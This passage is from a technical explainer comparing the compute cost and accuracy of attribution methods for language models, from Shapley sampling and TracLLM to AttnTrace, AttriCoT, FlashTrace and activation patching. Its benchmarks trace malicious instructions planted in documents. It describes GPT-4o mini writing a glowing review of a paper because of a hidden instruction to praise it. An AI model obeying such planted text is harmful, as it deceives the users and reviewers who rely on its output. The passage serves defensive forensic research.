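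SHAP, a software library for Shapley values, uses each random order twice. According to the documentation for a similar package from ModelOriented, the program starts with all p parts present, switches them off one by one, and then switches them on again in the same order, which takes 2p + 1 runs. Each part switches twice, and any other part is present for only one of those two switches. This splits an interaction between two parts equally, as the Shapley formula requires, so a single sweep gives exact values if parts interact only in pairs. Interactions among three or more parts need more sweeps.

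Sampling more orders can make the results much more accurate. Wang and colleagues planted the same malicious instruction five times in each document and had each method name five passages. On MuSiQue, precision, the share of named passages that contained planted text, rose from 0.68 with five sampled orders to 0.95 with 20. Using 20 orders took 1,876 seconds, about half an hour, for one output.

ContextCite, which they also tested, needs fewer runs. It scores the response on random subsets of the passages and fits a linear model that pushes most passages' weights to zero. By default, it uses 64 subsets regardless of n. That number can be enough only if few passages matter and their effects roughly add up. Even with 500 subsets, its precision on MuSiQue was 0.72.

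### CC-SHAP

Shapley values score the prompt's tokens, but they can also be used to check a written explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank do this with a measure called CC-SHAP. They argue that if an explanation is faithful, the prompt tokens should contribute to it in much the same way as they contributed to the answer.

They first compute a Shapley value φ for every prompt token j and every output token t. These values depend on how probable the output token was to begin with, so they divide each one by the total size of the contributions to that output token:

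r(j, t) = φ(j, t) / Σᵢ |φ(i, t)|

The ratios lie between −1 and 1, and negative contributions stay negative. Averaging them over the answer's tokens gives a list with one number for each prompt token, and averaging over the explanation's tokens gives a second list. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when they have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

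Suppose a prompt has three tokens and the answer has one. If the tokens' Shapley values for the answer are 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05, dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 0.5, gives ratios of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. If the average ratios for the explanation are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the cosine similarity between the two sets of ratios is 0.64. The model relied mainly on the first token to answer and on the second to explain.

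Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so the division makes no difference for a one-token answer, but for the explanation it gives every output token equal weight in the average. It can also inflate tiny, meaningless contributions to tokens that hardly depend on the prompt, so Parcalabescu and Frank added a check to catch these rare cases.

The budget of 2p + 1 masked inputs comes to 1,001 for the example's 500 prompt tokens. The answer and the explanation each need their own set of runs, for a total of 2,002. If the answer is a few tokens long and the explanation takes up the rest of the 2,000-token response, the runs process about 3 million tokens. That equals 1,200 forward passes over the full example and would take at least 52 seconds on an H100.

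This count assumes that one masked run scores every token of the explanation. The paper gives its equations for one output token at a time and does not specify how tokens share runs. Tokens can in principle share a run, because the model can score a fixed text in one pass. SHAP includes a wrapper that does this, taking a batch of masked prompts and a fixed target text and returning a score for each target token. Running the model separately for each explanation token would take about 2 million runs. The 2p + 1 figure also depends on the sampler. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, a worked example for generated text, uses a different one, the partition explainer.

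Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP takes about 4 minutes per example. The paraphrasing test takes about 3, mainly because the helper model writes the new text. CC-SHAP's hundreds of scoring runs can therefore take about as long as a test with two model calls, if those calls generate text. Tests with two calls and no helper, such as biasing features, take less time than either. The 4 minutes must be a typical figure rather than a minimum, because running all their tests on 100 examples took 6 to 36 hours per model and task, and 6 hours is only 3.6 minutes per example.

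CC-SHAP may recover some of this time by needing fewer repeats. Over three runs on 100 examples, its results varied little, while those of the other tests varied considerably because the model wrote a different explanation each time. Small variation means less when the scores are close together, though, and average CC-SHAP scores across 11 models and five tasks ranged only from −0.37 to 0.35.

### Gradients and attention

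With gradients, the number of passes doesn't depend on n. The gradient times input method takes the gradient of the target with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. It then multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the token's score. The score is a linear estimate of how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass cover all 500 tokens, and adding up token scores gives sentence scores without further passes.

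A straight line is a poor guide when the model responds to a change in a curved way. Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average along a path from a neutral baseline b, often all zeros, to the actual embedding x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gradᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Here gradᵢ is the gradient for token i at that point on the path. The scores for all tokens should add up to the difference in the target between the real prompt and the baseline, so a researcher can check whether m is large enough by measuring the gap between the two. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, equivalent to about 2.1 forward passes for the example. The total for 50 steps is about 104 forward passes, which is about a fifth of what leave-one-out needs for 500 tokens but five times what it needs for 20 sentences.

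Scoring prompt tokens by attention weights takes only one forward pass over the prompt and the finished response together. The researcher averages the attention from the response tokens to each prompt token across all 1,024 heads in the example.

| Method | Passes for n parts | 20 sentences | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention average | 1 forward | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
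| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 |
| Leave-one-out, with the unaltered run | n + 1 forward | 21 | 501 |
| Sampled Shapley, one sweep off and on | 2n + 1 forward | 41 | 1,001 |
| Exact Shapley | 2ⁿ forward | 1,048,576 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

Each pass processes the whole text, except in the Shapley methods, where it processes about half the prompt on average. For the first three rows, total computation therefore grows in proportion to the prompt's length, until the prompt is long enough for attention to dominate. For leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values, it grows with the square of the length.

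Methods that need few passes may be inaccurate. On the documents with planted instructions, a gradient score had a precision of only 0.06. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy over long contexts. They used the size of the gradient without multiplying by the embedding, so their result does not directly test gradient times input. Parcalabescu and Frank note that researchers dispute whether a high attention weight means a high influence.

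### Searching a long prompt by halves

A person investigating one bad output may only need the few passages that caused it. TracLLM finds the K most influential passages without scoring all n. It repeatedly splits the prompt in half until there are more than K groups, then estimates each group's Shapley value by sampling, treating each group as one part. It drops all but the K highest-scoring groups from the prompt, splits each remaining group in two and scores again. The search stops when every remaining group is a single passage.

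With 200 passages and K = 5, the first splits give 8 groups of 25 passages. Scoring one random order of m groups takes m runs, which process 1 + 2 + … + m groups in total.

| Round | Groups scored | Average passages per group | Passages read per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 900 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 688 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.3 | 344 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.1 | 172 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 | 86 |
| 6 | up to 10 | 1 | 55 |
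| Total | 58 | | 2,245 |

Plain sampled Shapley values need 200 runs per order and read 20,100 passages, so TracLLM makes about 3.4 times fewer runs and reads a ninth as many passages. Wang and colleagues report that, for e sampled orders, TracLLM needs on the order of K × e × log n runs, compared with e × n for plain Shapley. It reads on the order of K × e × L × n tokens, compared with e × L × n². With n = 200 and K = 5, the saving in tokens under these formulas would be 40 times, but the actual saving is nine times because the formulas leave out constant factors.

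The round-by-round count predicts the measured times fairly well. Wang and colleagues compared TracLLM with plain Shapley at 20 orders on retrieved collections of 50 texts, on MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, and on one synthetic document of 40,000 words.

| Approximate number of passages | Saving predicted from passages read | Measured saving in time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 112 (MuSiQue) | 5.1 times | 4.6 times |
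| 184 (NarrativeQA) | 8.2 times | 6.6 times |
| 400 | 18 times | 18 times |

TracLLM's times include two extra methods, leave-one-out and scoring each passage on its own, which it runs through the same search and combines with the Shapley scores. This may explain why most of the measured savings are smaller. The responses in these experiments were also short. If every run also scored the example's 2,000-token response, and each passage were 130 tokens long, the nine-fold saving at 200 passages would shrink to about seven-fold.

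The search assumes that a group containing an influential passage will look influential as a whole. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible passage if there are at most K of them and the output appears either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is. Real prompts can break these conditions. If a group contains one passage that strongly supports the response and another that strongly opposes it, the effects can cancel and the search may discard both. If influence is spread thinly over 50 passages, a list of five will miss most of the influence.

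When there may be more than K responsible passages, the researcher can remove the ones found and search again until the output changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average, which roughly doubles the computation. TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of each group's gains, because a passage that matters only in combination with others adds little in most orders. On one dataset this raised the precision of the Shapley version from 0.78 to 0.90, but the resulting scores are no longer Shapley values. They also can't replace the scores in CC-SHAP, because CC-SHAP needs a contribution from every prompt token and TracLLM sets everything outside its top K to zero.

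### Averaging attention over samples

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, return to attention weights, which avoid most of the reruns, and try to correct two faults in the simple average. One is that a passage's attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes the signal. AttnTrace averages only the five highest token weights in each passage.

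The other fault arises because the weights a token gives to the text before it add up to one, so passages that would each produce the same response have to share the attention. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the weight that any one of m such tokens can receive. When the tokens have identical representations in the attention head, the limit is 1/m, so ten such tokens get at most 10% each. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages each passage's score over them. Each sample is likely to contain fewer competing passages, so each of those can receive more weight.

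Thirty passes over 40% of the prompt read as much of it as 12 full passes, whatever the number of passages. For 200 passages, AttnTrace reads 2,400 in total, while TracLLM with 20 orders reads about 44,900, or 19 times as many. The measured times on MuSiQue differ by nearly the same factor:

| Method | Seconds per output | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attention average | 2.1 | 0.77 |
| Each passage alone | 4.2 | 0.94 |
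| Gradient | 8.8 | 0.06 |
| AttnTrace | 21.7 | 0.99 |
| Leave-one-out | 192 | 0.17 |
| TracLLM | 404 | 0.94 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 411 | 0.72 |
| Sampled Shapley, 5 orders | 456 | 0.68 |
| Sampled Shapley, 20 orders | 1,876 | 0.95 |

The task uses five copies of one instruction, which favours some of these methods over others. It is the worst case for leave-one-out, since removing one copy leaves four. Scoring each passage alone does as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, because each copy is enough to produce the output. When Wang, Zou and colleagues planted two texts that worked only together, scoring passages alone found 14% of them and TracLLM found 95%.

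In a repeat of that experiment, AttnTrace found 98% of the planted texts, the same share as TracLLM, when two passages worked only together. Sampling might have been expected to hurt it here, because a given pair appears in the same sample only about 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to attention itself, since each output token combines information from all the passages before it. With 30 samples, a pair also appears together about five times on average.

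AttnTrace relies on the assumption that high attention means high influence. Planted instructions are a favourable test of that assumption because they are written to take over the response. They also provide a known correct answer, which ordinary prompts lack, so these precision figures don't show how well any of the methods would rank many modest influences.

For models whose attention weights are not public, Wang and colleagues run AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B, giving it the other model's response. In one case, GPT-4o mini wrote a glowing review of an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and gave its highest score to the passage containing the instruction. Such a result is useful for finding an attack, but it is limited as a test of faithfulness because the scores describe how Llama processes the text, and GPT-4o mini may have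 processed it differently. More computation wouldn't solve this problem.

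## How does the cost grow with the length of the answer?

The attribution methods described so far give each part of the prompt one score for the whole response. For a long response, a researcher may also want to know which of its sentences a part of the prompt affected, and which earlier sentences affected later ones. The running example has 120 possible causes (20 prompt sentences and 100 response sentences) and 100 possible effects. A table of all the influences has a column for each cause and a row for each effect, and the amount of computation depends on whether a method fills it in column by column or row by row.

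### One pass per cause or one pass per target

Suppose a researcher removes one sentence and scores the remaining text. A single forward pass gives new probabilities for every later token, so it shows what that sentence did to everything after it and fills one column. A backward pass gives the gradient of one target for every earlier token, so it fills one row. This gives a simple rule:

- An intervention costs one forward pass per cause and shows every effect of that cause.
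- A gradient costs one backward pass per target and estimates the influence of every cause on that target.

Whether forward or backward passes are fewer depends on how many parts of the prompt and how many response tokens are being tested. Finding which of 500 prompt tokens led to a one-token answer takes 500 forward passes or one backward pass. Finding how each of 20 prompt sentences affected each of 2,000 response tokens takes 20 forward passes or 2,000 backward passes.

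The researcher's choice of target determines how much compute the gradients take. All the backward passes can share one forward pass if the software keeps the activations from that pass. The times below assume an H100 running at its peak speed.

| Targets | Backward passes | Total cost in forward passes | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response token | 2,000 | 2,150 | 94 seconds |
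| Each response sentence | 100 | 109 | 4.8 seconds |
| Whole response, summed | 1 | 2.1 | 0.09 seconds |

A backward pass only has to cover the text up to its target. Software that skips the rest processes about 60% of the text on average, which cuts the cost in the first row to about 1,240 forward passes.

Summing the log-probabilities of all the response tokens makes the amount of computation almost independent of the response's length. But the sum doesn't show which part of the response a cause affected, and opposite effects cancel. If a prompt sentence raises the log-probability of one response sentence by 2 and lowers another's by 2, its total effect is zero and the prompt sentence looks irrelevant.

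Long reasoning can also hide a prompt sentence's effect on the answer when log-probabilities are summed over the whole output. A sentence that raises the log-probability of each of 1,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01 adds 10 to the sum. Another that raises only the answer token's log-probability, by 3, adds just 3, although it multiplies that token's probability by about 20. Measures such as CC-SHAP can't use this sum because they rescale the contributions to each output token before averaging.

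### Removing every sentence in turn

AttriCoT, a method from *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), fills the whole table by interventions. The researcher divides the prompt into S units and the response into T units, which are usually sentences. The program removes one unit, runs the model on the remaining text and records the average log-probability per token of each later response unit. Repeating this for every unit takes S + T forward passes, or 120 in the example, plus one for the unaltered text if its probabilities aren't already available.

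The program then fits a linear model for each response unit t:

average log-probability of unit t ≈ γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ · [prompt unit s is present] + Σᵣ βᵣₜ · [response unit r is present]

The second sum runs over the response units before t. Each bracket is 1 if the unit is in the text and 0 if the program removed it, and α and β are the importance scores.

With one removal per unit and no penalty on the size of the scores, there are just enough measurements to fit the regression exactly, so each score equals the drop in log-probability when that unit is removed. If a response sentence averages −0.2 per token in the original text and −0.9 without prompt sentence 3, that prompt sentence scores 0.7. The regression is needed only when the researcher also removes units in combination or penalises large scores.

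In the example, the 120 passes give 6,950 scores: 2,000 from prompt sentences to response sentences and 4,950 between response sentences. They would take at least about 5 seconds on an H100. Prefix caching roughly halves the work. At the level of sentences, interventions (120 forward passes) therefore take almost the same amount of compute as gradients (one forward and 100 backward passes). This favours interventions, because they measure an actual change in the output, while gradients only estimate it.

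Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with a sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). That method leaves each sentence in the text but blocks all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head, then measures how much the model's predictions change at each later token. It takes the same number of forward passes as AttriCoT. Wei and colleagues tested both methods on four reasoning models and five sets of questions. For each response sentence, they removed the highest-ranked earlier units step by step and measured how far the sentence's log-probability fell. This check needs additional forward passes.

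AttriCoT did better than the stronger version of sentence masking in 19 of the 20 combinations, by margins from under 1% to 21%. The exception was Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where masking was slightly ahead. Part of the advantage may come from the check, because AttriCoT's scores are themselves drops in log-probability after a removal, while masking measures a different change after a different intervention.

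Another method is to prompt a language model to rank the causes of each response sentence. This requires generating one reply per sentence, which takes far more time than scoring. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 41% to 131% higher than the best prompted ranking, depending on the model under study. The prompted models included GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger than the models under study, so neither its size nor the extra generation made up for the lack of measurements.

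Wei and colleagues doubled the number of passes by also removing randomly chosen pairs of units, and the scores rose by about 1% or less. Pairs matter most when a model restates a fact from the prompt in its reasoning, since removing either copy alone may change little. But a random pair will rarely contain both copies, and a linear model can't represent the interaction between them. Wei and colleagues list the linear equations and the simple removals as limitations.

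Reducing the number of full forward passes lowered scores sharply. One variant, which needs access to the model's internals, runs one full pass and then sets the attention to a unit to zero in a single layer. It sends the altered result through a short network, mainly one feed-forward block and the output matrix, instead of the layers that normally follow. This replaces 120 full passes with one full pass and 120 very short ones. Even with the best choice of layer, the variant scored only 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT on GSM8K, about the same as many of the prompted rankings.

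### Writing the rest again

AttriCoT and sentence masking keep the later text fixed, so they measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same sentences but don't show what it would write instead. If an early sentence sets a plan and later sentences carry it out, the later sentences stay in the text after the early one is removed and can still lead the model to the same answer.

Bogdan and colleagues therefore also resampled the text. They cut a response off before a given sentence and had the model write a new continuation and answer, 100 times for each sentence. They then compared the answers when the original sentence was present with the answers when the model had written something different in its place. The difference includes the sentence's indirect effects, because the model can write different later steps.

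In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four, which would have led to the answer 20. At sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer after each sentence, as in the early-answering test, missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculations that followed from it. Across the 20 responses studied, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt mattered most under resampling, while calculation steps had the largest effects under forced answers.

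Resampling takes far more computation than keeping the text fixed. A continuation from a random point in a response of M tokens averages M/2 tokens, so one continuation from each of T sentences takes about T × M/2 tokens. That is 100,000 tokens in the example, and 100 continuations per sentence take 10 million. An H100 would need at least 14 minutes to generate them, even with the large batches that gave 0.17 seconds per response. AttriCoT's passes take about 5 seconds. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the text fixed.

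The responses in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. By the same arithmetic, resampling every sentence 100 times takes about 30 million tokens per response. Stopping once the model has settled on an answer skips only the shortest continuations. If the model settles three-quarters of the way through, skipping the last quarter of the sentences saves only a sixteenth of the tokens.

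The number of continuations is also hard to reduce. With 100 of them, the margin of error on the share of correct answers is already about 10 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues also discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original, since these don't show what happens without it. Few continuations are therefore usable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence.

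If the response doubles in length and its sentences stay the same size, the number of sentences doubles too. Most of these methods then process between three and four times as much text:

| Method | Tokens processed, 2,000-token response | Tokens processed, 4,000-token response | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one summed target | 5,000 | 9,000 | 1.8 times |
| Gradient for each sentence | 252,500 | 904,500 | 3.6 times |
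| Removing each sentence in turn | 300,000 | 990,000 | 3.3 times |
| Gradient for each token | 5 million | 18 million | 3.6 times |
| Resampling, 100 continuations per sentence | 10 million | 40 million | 4 times |

The computation needed for resampling grows with the square of the response's length. For removals and separate gradients, growth approaches that rate when the response is much longer than the prompt. A researcher can avoid the quadratic growth by using longer units, such as paragraphs, but the results would be less specific. With 100 units for a 4,000-token response, removing each unit would take 540,000 tokens and resampling would take 20 million.

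The fixed-text methods don't reproduce the results of resampling. Bogdan and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.20 between the sentence-to-sentence effects measured by masking and those measured by resampling. The correlation was 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects probably matter more. They consider this agreement substantial because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but it is too weak for masking to replace resampling when a researcher wants to know which sentence changed the answer.

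### Credit that stops at the reasoning

Gradients and similar methods have a related problem with long responses. When a model reasons before answering, the text just before the answer often nearly states it, so an attribution of the answer gives most of the credit to the reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had to find facts scattered through a long prompt. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. When they ranked only the prompt tokens, the top 10% included 26% of the tokens containing the facts if the model answered directly, but less than 10% of them if it reasoned first.

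One remedy is to attribute the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the prompt. The second step has to explain up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, and a method that handles one target token at a time has to run once for each. AttnLRP, which Pan and colleagues used for these measurements, works this way and needs one backward pass per target token. Integrated gradients takes longer. With 50 steps per target, 2,000 tokens would take 100,000 backward passes. Pan and colleagues say that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain one generation of 5,000 tokens, or about 7 seconds per token.

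Their method, FlashTrace, treats a whole span of text as one target. It builds on earlier methods that follow vectors through the network. In each attention head, source token j sends target token i the vector αᵢⱼvⱼ, where α is the attention weight and v depends only on the source. The sum over all the targets in a span S is therefore

Σᵢ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ αᵢⱼ, for i in S

The program can add up the attention weights first and compute each source vector once, however long the span is. It then scores each source by how much the total size of the span's summed vector would shrink without that source's contribution, or zero if the vector would grow. Adding up the weights still takes more work for longer spans, but adding two numbers takes far less computation than an operation on a vector with thousands of entries.

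FlashTrace first attributes the answer, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a new target made from the reasoning. Each such step back is called a hop and takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods, and find that even one hop back through the reasoning improves the results. FlashTrace saves compute by summing the target. As with any summed target, it can't show which reasoning token a source influenced, and contributions that point in opposite directions cancel before scoring.

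Tracing a few hops may still miss influence that travels through many weak links. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images, which are split into small patches and entered as tokens. In one example, the answer depended on a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the relevant patch 164th of 176. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

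Their method, VTRACE, runs one forward pass and uses its activations to build a matrix W of direct influences between every pair of tokens. To include the indirect ones, it multiplies the influences along each path and adds up the paths. If token A influences B by 0.5, B influences C by 0.4 and A influences C directly by 0.1, the total from A to C is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Influence only runs forward in the text, so no path can loop and the sum has an exact solution:

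R = W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and W has been rescaled so that its largest entry is 1. One matrix inversion covers paths of every length and every target. The number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the text length, but for 2,500 tokens it is about 5 × 10⁹, less than a thousandth of a forward pass. VTRACE runs three more forward passes to balance image scores against text scores.

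In Yuan and colleagues' tests, VTRACE took 0.24 seconds to explain one span and 0.26 seconds to explain every generated token. It doesn't need a separate pass for each target because it computes no gradients. It estimates influence from the attention weights and vectors of a single forward pass, so its accuracy depends on how well these reflect causal influence.

Adding up the paths moves most of the credit to earlier text:

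| Where the credit lies | Direct influence only | All paths |
|---|---|---|
| A generated token's credit: the token directly before it | 22% | 5% |
| A generated token's credit: tokens more than 20 positions back | 42% | 75% |
| The answer's credit: the image | 0.7% | 8.5% |

The image's share of the credit was 1.6% with paths of up to two steps and 6.2% with paths of up to eight, so a method that stops after two or three steps would miss most of it. A shift in credit doesn't prove that the new scores are better, so Yuan and colleagues also removed the top-ranked tokens from the input. The response's probability fell more slowly when the ranking left out indirect paths, with an area under the curve of 0.273 instead of 0.187 (lower is better).

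These results come from image questions and models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the balance may differ for long text prompts. VTRACE also keeps only positive influences, so it discards the influence of a sentence that pushed the model away from its answer.

### Two forward passes and one reverse pass

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs and avoids the hops by using the summed log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, as its target. A prompt token that shaped the reasoning then gets credit for the reasoning tokens it made more likely. The reasoning tokens can't get any credit, because only prompt tokens receive scores.

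The program runs the model twice on the same response. The first run uses the original prompt. In the second, a neutral marker (the token that normally ends a text) replaces every prompt token whose influence the researcher wants to measure. DeltaTrace divides the difference between the two log-probabilities among those tokens.

An ordinary backward pass would divide the change in output poorly because it uses the slope at a single point. Suppose one step of the network squares its input, which is 1 in the reference run and 3 in the original run. The output changes by 8, from 1 to 9. The slope at 3 is 6, which predicts a change of 6 × 2 = 12. DeltaTrace instead uses the slope of the secant, the straight line between the two points. That slope is 8 / 2 = 4, which gives a change of exactly 4 × 2 = 8.

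Attention multiplies weights by values, and both can differ between the runs, so the program uses averages to split the change in their product. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. The program credits the weight with its change times the average value (0.4 × 2 = 0.8) and the value with its change times the average weight (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). Similar rules cover the other operations in the network, so the token scores add up exactly to the measured difference. With integrated gradients, the scores add up only approximately, and only with enough steps.

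The number of operations is equivalent to at least 3.1 forward passes for the example, with two for the runs and about 1.1 for the reverse pass. The program also recomputes each layer's activations during the reverse pass to save memory, which could add as many as two more. The number of passes doesn't depend on the length of the prompt or the response.

The computation in each pass grows with the length of the answer, and the attention part grows with the square of the text length, as in any forward pass. DeltaTrace computes the attention weights in small blocks and reuses the memory, so its additional memory grows only in proportion to the text length.

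Liang and colleagues timed DeltaTrace and one-hop FlashTrace on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace 12.16, or roughly 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per example. Peak memory, including the model weights, was 18.76 gigabytes for DeltaTrace and 21.49 for FlashTrace. If the weights take about 16 gigabytes, DeltaTrace used under 3 gigabytes of working memory and FlashTrace about 5.5. The difference in time is so small that quality and memory matter more when choosing between them.

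Liang and colleagues tested quality by masking the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and measuring how quickly the response's probability fell. DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace was best on the other three, which were retrieval tasks that asked for several keys at once. DeltaTrace also found more of the planted evidence than FlashTrace in all six retrieval tasks, by 6 to 24 percentage points.

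The masking test suits DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-text marker DeltaTrace uses and scores the same full response, so it measures almost the same quantity that DeltaTrace divides up. The planted-evidence results are stronger support because that test doesn't give DeltaTrace this advantage.

DeltaTrace can also handle facts that appear twice in a prompt, which leave-one-out misses, because its reference run masks all the chosen tokens together. Masking both copies lowers the response's probability, and DeltaTrace divides this drop among the masked tokens. Each copy's share depends on the splitting rules, and a different reference text could change the scores.

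DeltaTrace still handles only one target per reverse pass. Getting signed scores for each of the 100 response sentences therefore takes 100 reverse passes, although they can all use the same two forward runs.

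## How does the cost grow with the number of layers and components?

A circuit is a claim about the inside of the network, so removing words from a prompt can't test it. The researcher has to change what individual components pass on and see whether the output changes. There are far more components than prompt tokens. The running example has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and about half a million neurons, and each produces a separate activation at each of the 2,500 token positions.

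### Swapping one activation at a time

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find the components that handle the landmark, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
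2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the target, for instance the log-probability of "Rome" minus that of "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the Louvre prompt.
4. Let the rest of the run continue as normal and record how far the target moves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

If the target barely changes, the component probably doesn't carry the difference between the landmarks. Setting the activation to zero would be a less specific test, because it would also remove whatever else the component carries, such as the fact that the sentence is in English. Swapping in an activation from a closely matched prompt preserves the information the two prompts share.

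Steps 1 and 2 happen once per prompt pair, while step 3 takes one forward pass per component. Testing all the example's heads therefore takes 1,024 patched passes, plus the two unpatched ones. To find out at which token each head matters, the researcher has to test every head separately at every position, which raises the count to 1,024 × 2,500 = 2.56 million patched passes. The two prompts must then have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

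The number of neurons depends on the size of the feed-forward blocks. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* assumes four neurons for each unit of width, a common ratio, which gives 16,384 neurons per layer in its example.

| Component | Number of patched passes | Shortest possible time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 1.4 seconds |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 45 seconds |
| Layer at one position | 80,000 | 58 minutes |
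| Neuron | 524,288 | 6.4 hours |
| Attention head at one position | 2.56 million | 31 hours |
| Neuron at one position | 1.31 billion | 1.8 years |

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give a figure for a larger model. They count 2.7 × 10⁹ neuron components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Four neurons per unit of width makes 32,768 per layer, and

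80 layers × 32,768 neurons × 1,024 positions = 2.68 × 10⁹.

One pass over 1,024 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations in a model of that size, so the full sweep would take more than 12 years of H100 time.

These counts are for one prompt pair. A single pair can be misleading, since a head might respond to one particular name or city, so researchers usually average over many. Kramár and colleagues used 120 pairs for a task in which the model must supply the right name to complete sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". A sweep over the example's heads with 120 pairs would take about 123,000 passes.

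The number of runs can double again because activations can be swapped in either direction. The steps above put an activation from the altered prompt into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising puts an original activation into the altered run and checks whether it restores the original answer. Suppose component C needs input from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so a noising sweep finds both, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone changes nothing because B is still right, but denoising A is enough to restore the answer. A researcher who doesn't know which arrangement the model uses needs both sweeps.

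Short prompts keep the computation manageable. The bar sentence is about 15 tokens long, so patching every head at every position takes 15,360 passes over 15 tokens each, which processes as many tokens as about 92 passes over the running example. The computation for a per-position sweep grows with the square of the text length, because a longer text has more components to patch and requires more work per pass.

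### Recomputing only what changes

A patched run can start at the patched layer, because the earlier layers compute exactly what they computed in the unpatched run. If the researcher patches a head in layer 20, the program can load the stored activations from layer 19 and start at layer 20. Averaged over the 32 layers, each patched run then recomputes about half of the network, and the sweep over heads takes 23 seconds instead of 45.

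Prefix caching halves the work again on average. A patch at position 1,000 leaves positions 1 to 999 unchanged in every layer, so the program can skip them. Together, the two savings reduce the per-position sweep over heads from 31 hours to about 8.

Researchers can skip patches at positions before the first token where the two prompts differ, because the activations there are identical in both runs and swapping them changes nothing. If the prompts first differ at token 250, this removes the first tenth of the example's positions.

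These savings shorten a sweep by a roughly constant factor, around two for whole heads and four for heads at single positions, so they don't change how the cost grows. The neuron sweep of Chinchilla would still take about three years.

### Patching in groups

A researcher can reduce the number of passes by patching several components together. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse components, such as whole layers, and moving to finer ones only where those have an effect. In the example, the researcher could patch each head at all positions at once, which takes 1,024 passes, and then patch only the 20 most important heads position by position, which takes another 50,000. The total is about a fiftieth of the full 2.56 million.

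Kramár and colleagues tested versions of this idea that need no knowledge of the model's structure. One version groups components into random blocks, patches each block as a unit, and then tests each component in the blocks with the largest effects. With blocks of 250, the example's 2.56 million components make 10,240 blocks. If 20 of those blocks are selected, testing their components takes another 5,000 passes.

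Another version arranges the blocks in a hierarchy and splits them repeatedly. If only one of N components had any effect, and each block split into B smaller ones, finding that component would take about B × log_B(N) passes. Kramár and colleagues point out that B = 3 is the whole number that minimizes this, which gives around 40 passes for 2.56 million components. Real behaviours involve many components, so the search has to follow many branches and takes much longer.

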